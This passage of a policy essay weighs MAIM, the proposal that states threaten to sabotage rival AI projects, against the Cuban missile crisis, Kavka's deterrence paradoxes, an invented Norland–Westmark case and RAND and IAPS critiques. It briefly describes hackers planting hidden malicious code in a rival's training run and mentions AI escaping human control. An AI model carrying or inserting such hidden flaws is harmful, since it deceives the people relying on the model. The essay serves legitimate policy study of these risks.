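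Kennedy's complaint about a large country attacking a small one does not apply between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and large cyber forces. After Stokes's proposal, Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened missile attacks on the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centres, as 三立新聞網 reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Thousands might still die in such an exchange, but neither side would be helpless. The complaint would apply if a great power used the same escalation ladder against a weaker state that had an ambitious AI project and could not hit back.

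Under MAIM, a weaker state can also attack a stronger one that is about to pull ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work. An attack by the weaker state would resemble Pearl Harbor more closely in this respect than the proposed strike on Cuba did, because Japan was much weaker than the United States in 1941.

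### The case for the threat

Researchers at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that tries to gain total power over the others is the aggressor, and its rivals are trying to preserve some balance. They say governments could consider an attempt to gain such power an act of war.

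The best argument for such threats is the danger that a rival project could lose control of its AI. Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened the United States and its allies, whereas an AI that nobody could control would threaten people everywhere, including the citizens of the country that built it. A state that acted to prevent this might be protecting people in countries that had no say in the project and no means of stopping it. It would not be seeking a military advantage, for which Robert Kennedy refused to sacrifice moral standing.

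But a government that argues this way has to apply the argument to itself. In 1962 George Ball feared that the world would condemn Americans as hypocrites. If the United States attacked a Chinese project on the ground that nobody could control superintelligence, while American companies raced to build it, the charge of hypocrisy would be fair. MAIM avoids that charge only if each side accepts that the other may do the same. That is a lot to ask of the United States. Stokes cites an estimate that American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, so American data centres might well be the first targets. Most Americans would see an unannounced attack on those centres as a second Pearl Harbor.

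Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that governments will come to accept threats against rival AI projects, but their prediction does not justify making those threats.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Supporters of MAIM can also say that the attacks on the upper rungs are meant never to happen. If the threat works, no state makes a bid for dominance and no bombing takes place. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary. Robert Kennedy's speech of 19 October 1962 was about carrying out an attack, but he was willing to threaten one. In *Thirteen Days* he recalls telling Ambassador Dobrynin on 27 October that if the Soviets did not remove the missile bases, the United States would remove them. So he did not think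 it wrong to threaten an attack if the other side had time to retreat. The harder question is whether a state may threaten an attack that it would be wrong to make.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) took up this question in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, with nuclear retaliation in mind. He was arguing against the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. He imagined a situation with four features:

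- An agent can probably prevent a terrible and unjust offence only by intending to retaliate in a way that would harm innocent people.
- The intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The retaliation would do great harm, but not much more than the offence itself.
- If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concluded that it could be right to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong, because the intention saves lives and acting on it would only add to the dead. This leads to a second paradox, which is that a rational and good person who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it. To make the threat sincerely, such a person would have to become morally worse, and Kavka thought that trying to do so might sometimes be right.

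MAIM does not fit this pattern well. Nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it was meant to deter, when it can no longer prevent anything, whereas a state would sabotage an AI project to stop the feared harm before it happened. If the danger is real and the sabotage would succeed, there may be no conclusive reason against carrying it out, and a defender of MAIM does not need Kavka's argument. The defender does need it if the attack would be wrong, because the intelligence is doubtful or the likely result is a nuclear war, and must then show that the threat would very likely work.

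Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a rival might race ahead at all costs, and say that other states should then apply "escalating interventions" to show their resolve. Their plan therefore includes some sabotage even when deterrence is failing. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which had included bombing three months before they wrote. The wording has also not always distinguished threatening sabotage from carrying it out. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum summary of the paper, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", where the paper has them threaten to do so.

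Kavka's argument might therefore excuse a threat to bomb data centres if everyone involved hoped and expected never to carry it out. Covert sabotage that a government expects to use as a signal has to be justified as an act, so the argument cannot excuse it. The signal may also be misread, and thezvi doubts that states could reliably keep either sabotage or missile strikes confined to AI.

### An invented case

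Suppose a country called Norland discovers that its rival, Westmark, has handed its AI research over to AI systems at one large site, 40 kilometres from the nearest town. Three hundred people work there at any time. Norland's analysts think there is a 60% chance that the project is a bid for dominance and a 40% chance that it is an ordinary commercial one. If it is a bid for dominance, they expect it to succeed in about six months. Both countries have nuclear weapons.

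Norland could sabotage the project in secret without killing anyone, but the plan depends entirely on surprise. If Norland gave warning, Westmark would search its systems and shut the intruders out.

It could bomb the site without warning. This is the option most like the air strike that Robert Kennedy opposed. The bombing might kill 300 people, with a 40% chance that they were only building a commercial product.

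Norland could instead issue an ultimatum, giving Westmark 72 hours to stop the work or evacuate the site. In 1962 ExComm feared that a warning would let Soviet crews hide the missiles or make them ready to fire. In three days Westmark cannot hide a giant data centre or, unless the project is much further along than Norland believes, use an unfinished AI system against Norland. Westmark can copy the trained model to another site, probably within hours, but a careful developer would already keep copies elsewhere, so even an unannounced strike might not destroy them all. A warning would also give Westmark time to bring in air defences, threaten retaliation or propose a summit, and these drawbacks are much the same as they were in 1962.

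Norland would thus lose less by announcing a bombing than the United States seemed likely to lose in 1962, but it would lose nearly all the benefit of covert sabotage by announcing it. If Norland's leaders objected only to surprise, they would have to prefer an announced bombing to secret sabotage that killed nobody. An evacuation could save the 300 workers, but the bombing would still be far more likely to start a war. Robert Kennedy's objection makes better sense here as a concern for people who cannot escape an attack than as a rule against secrecy.

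The fourth option stops short of an attack. Norland could publish its evidence, persuade its allies to stop selling chips and spare parts to Westmark, and demand an inspection. This is the closest equivalent to the blockade and shares the weakness Bundy saw in it: it does not remove what is already there. But Norland has six months, while President Kennedy thought he had days.

Norland would also learn something from Westmark's response to the demand. Suppose Westmark would refuse inspection nine times out of ten if it were making a bid for dominance, and three times out of ten if it were only protecting commercial secrets. A refusal would then raise the probability of a bid from 60% to about 82%. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival which hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. But on these figures, if Norland attacked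 after a refusal, there would still be nearly one chance in five that the project was commercial. Hartung's objection would still apply, even if Norland had given Westmark every warning that Robert Kennedy asked for.

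## 2025 and 2026: whether a strike would work, and the alternatives

Even a government sure of its right to attack a rival's AI project would have to ask whether an attack would stop the project. President Kennedy decided against an air strike on Cuba partly because his generals could not promise to destroy every missile. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have raised similar doubts about MAIM.

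### Too many targets and no clear threshold

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published the main RAND criticism in 2025, and Mazarr restated it in 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

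Whether the list runs to hundreds of targets depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to spoil one training run might need to damage only one site. To keep the rival from starting again, the attacker would have to destroy most of the large data centres that could take over the work, along with every copy of the model. Planners in 1962 had a similar problem, as newly found missile sites and air defences kept lengthening their list.

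It is also unclear when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would offer anyone total dominance. A rival could take advantage of this by "salami-slicing", which Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS describes as adding computing power and enlarging training runs little by little, so that no one step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would watch for the point when AI systems take over AI research, but Delaney notes that this too would happen gradually.

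The attacker would therefore depend on intelligence about how far a rival had got, and the RAND researchers doubt that it could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat of sabotage might even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could probably block any attempt.

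Other specialists also worry about this uncertain period but disagree about the remedy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), written with Miles Brundage and others, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because governments would spend less time guessing about one another's progress. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, since companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, which competitors in a close race have good reasons to avoid.

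### The case that sabotage could work

Defenders of MAIM can answer much of this by arguing that an attack only needs to cause a delay. In the IAPS review, Delaney imagines China attacking American projects and counts the attacks as effective if they delay American AI development by at least six months. An attacker could achieve that without hitting hundreds of targets. Delaney writes that computing power is "very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy". The victim could move its work underground or spread it over many sites, but this would take time and money, so even a successful defence would cause some delay. Hendrycks and colleagues also base their case on the "relative ease" of sabotage.

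Delaney also makes the subtler argument that hackers might plant malicious code in a training run, or merely say they had, and that the owner might then be afraid to use the resulting model for military purposes. This may be the strongest part of the case, because copying a model to another site to save it from bombs would also copy any hidden flaw. But the attacker would have to get into the developer's systems, and a developer who found the flaw could go back to an earlier version.

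Delaney points out that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. The comparison is helpful but makes MAIM look slightly stronger than it is. A country that shoots down an intruder is defending its own airspace, and the intruder knows where the border is, whereas a country that bombs a foreign data centre is crossing the border itself.

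A six-month delay helps only if someone uses the time well. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI development, which would make a joint slowdown easier for Washington to accept. If the attacker used the time to catch up instead, there would soon be two dangerous projects.

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will cause a delay of six months or more, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about the politics of both countries as well as the mechanics of sabotage. Delaney treats whether the result would be good as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear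 war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they have more time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one that America dominated.

### How the odds multiply

The chance that a particular attack removes a real threat is also a product of several uncertain steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that an attack has a 50% chance of destroying enough of the project to stop it, whatever its purpose. There are then four equally likely results:

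| | The attack stops the project | The project survives |
|---|---|---|
| **It was a bid for dominance** | 25% | 25% |
| **It was an ordinary project** | 25% | 25% |

The attacker wanted only the top left result. In the top right, the threat remains, and the rival now has strong reasons to hurry and hide its work. In the bottom row, the attacker has risked a war over a project that threatened nobody.

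Better intelligence would help less if the work were spread across many sites. In the invented case of Norland and Westmark, Westmark's refusal of an inspection left Norland 82% sure that Westmark was seeking dominance. Suppose Westmark had divided its project among ten sites, any of which could carry on alone, and each bombing had a 90% chance of success. If those chances were independent, Norland would destroy all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Its chance of removing a real threat would be 0.82 × 0.35, or about 29%.

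With a 25% chance of removing a real threat, an attack is worth making only if the harm it would prevent is more than four times the harm it would cause. If even a real bid for dominance would end in disaster only half the time, the disaster would have to be more than eight times as harmful as the attack. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone may accept those odds. But this calculation compares the attack only with doing nothing, and a government also has to compare it with other ways to reduce the danger. A failed attack might rule those out by ending all cooperation.

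### Would AGI end nuclear deterrence?

The harm that a strike is supposed to prevent is in dispute. Much of the case for MAIM depends on the fear that a country with superintelligence could make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that AI systems could do this by using sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. An article in Lawfare says the winner could then dictate terms to the rest of the world, but adds that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

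The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will give no country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test a solution under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with enormous economic and military advantages from AGI would therefore be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely.

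If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race might lose wealth and influence, but it could still protect its independence. It would have much less reason to risk a strike, and striking would be no safer, because its rival would also keep its nuclear weapons. George Ball reasoned similarly in 1962, when he recommended a blockade partly because he thought the Soviet missiles made little strategic difference.

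Fearon's argument is about AGI, and it is weaker for superintelligence because nobody can list in advance what a much more intelligent system might invent. Even so, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. Delaney observes in the IAPS review that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

The argument leaves two issues unresolved. First, nuclear deterrence offers no protection against an AI that nobody controls, because such a system has no cities to lose. Second, governments act on what they believe. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a country to attack even if such a strike were not technically feasible. That is a good reason to expect trouble, but a mistaken fear would not justify the attack.

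### Data centres as targets in 2026

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Delaney had written that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside the accepted rules of international conduct, and the Iranian attacks make those rules look weaker. But the attacks are poor evidence that bombing would stop an AI project. Iran was already in a conflict, and the buildings stood in smaller neighbouring countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes a more ordinary motive for such attacks, to harm a rival. Damaging one building can achieve that, but preventing superintelligence requires stopping the work itself.

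Jacob Stokes's proposal that autumn was about prevention, though press accounts often confused what he wrote with what he said afterwards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published his report on 27 August. Its executive summary does not mention military strikes. Besides the scenario exercise, it recommends better ways to track progress towards AGI and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to 华侨网, the report also lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures, including preventive strikes on data centres before China has AGI.

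At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier officials had learned about nuclear weapons and then reasoned back from the science to policy. Wilkins combined this spoken remark with a written passage about bombing, while 华侨网 reported that Stokes had compared the strikes themselves to that earlier study of nuclear weapons. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed a plain call to bomb to Stokes.

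Stokes was asking officials to prepare for a decision, and they might well conclude from an exercise that they would never know enough to attack. His own summary for CNAS gives reasons for that conclusion. He writes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that its arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. He also thinks that China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, and might always be. These points make it harder to show that a particular Chinese data centre is a threat that bombs could remove. US intelligence agencies would have to identify which buildings to hit, but Stokes concedes, as 华侨网 notes, that for decades the United States has not organised them to gather technological secrets.

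Preparing for a strike has effects even if no strike takes place. 华侨网 acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but complained that discussing strikes so openly would poison the atmosphere. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 gives a fuller account of Hu Xijin's response in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). Hu wanted China to treat a strike as a declaration of war, respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and targets on the American mainland, and keep building up its nuclear forces. He said he did not want a war and that only the prospect of very severe consequences would prevent one.

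Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. In early September, 愛傳媒 reported, citing Reuters, that the first formal talks on AI safety were due in the middle of the month, before a meeting between the two leaders planned for the 24th. Stokes said at the online event that, at best, both sides would call the talks constructive.

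### Alternatives to a strike

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. The first is threatening and responding, and Hu's threat of retaliation is an example. It works best against an open attack such as a missile strike, and much less well against covert sabotage, because a victim cannot credibly threaten an attacker it may never identify. The second, protecting and preempting, consists of hardening, hiding and backing up AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. The third is reassuring and rewarding. A country that is ahead can open its projects to view or share some of its technology, so that its rival prefers peace to a strike.

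Reassurance is the alternative most like how the Cuban crisis ended. Khrushchev was under pressure from the blockade, but he withdrew the missiles in return for American promises, including a pledge not to invade Cuba. But in Mueller's scheme, the country with the feared project reassures the others. In 1962 the United States, which felt threatened by the Soviet missiles, made the concessions.

Mazarr proposes a pledge much like the one about Cuba. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington would make this official doctrine. They could then cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He combines the pledge with better intelligence about foreign AI projects, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes protecting data centres from attack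 and preparing society for AI-related disasters. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so.

An obvious objection is that such pledges are weakest where countries most need them, and Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The United States gave its pledge about Cuba in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles, and it could use ships and aircraft to watch them leave. It is harder to observe whether a country is keeping a promise not to attack. Everyone would know about a missile strike, but a country could carry out covert sabotage and deny it.

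A country that is behind also needs to know what the leading country will do after it has won. In the IAPS review, Delaney doubts that the United States could make any promise beforehand that would still bind it once it had overwhelming power. He suggests that the promise could instead be built into the AI itself. American developers could instruct their systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to create a new system without that restriction. He expects Washington to be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the instructions were real and that the system followed them.

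Inspection might make promises more believable, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that it would be difficult because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree on standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. This could reduce some suspicions, but it would not help much with a bid for superintelligence, which might look like civilian research until late in the process.

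Mazarr's emphasis on resilience also conflicts with MAIM. He wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure to protect it from a first strike. A rival that believes in MAIM would see this as preparation for a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening combined with secrecy as evidence of such a bid. Delaney finds the same conflict in practical advice. People who favour MAIM might want data centres in remote places, with security loose enough for rivals to see inside and sabotage them if necessary, while those who would rather the United States raced ahead might want it to harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. A government cannot easily do both, and if it chooses resilience it will need to be unusually open about its intentions.

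In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that requires no promises from anyone. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

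This strategy is less forceful than the blockade, which came with a demand that the missiles leave Cuba. The United States could begin at once, without China's agreement and without knowing how close China was to AGI, so the problems of trust and intelligence matter much less. The preparations would also be useful if the technology arrived slowly or from an unexpected country. But the strategy leaves the rival's project running. If the main danger is that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, the United States would rely on its defences to withstand a system more capable than the people who built them.
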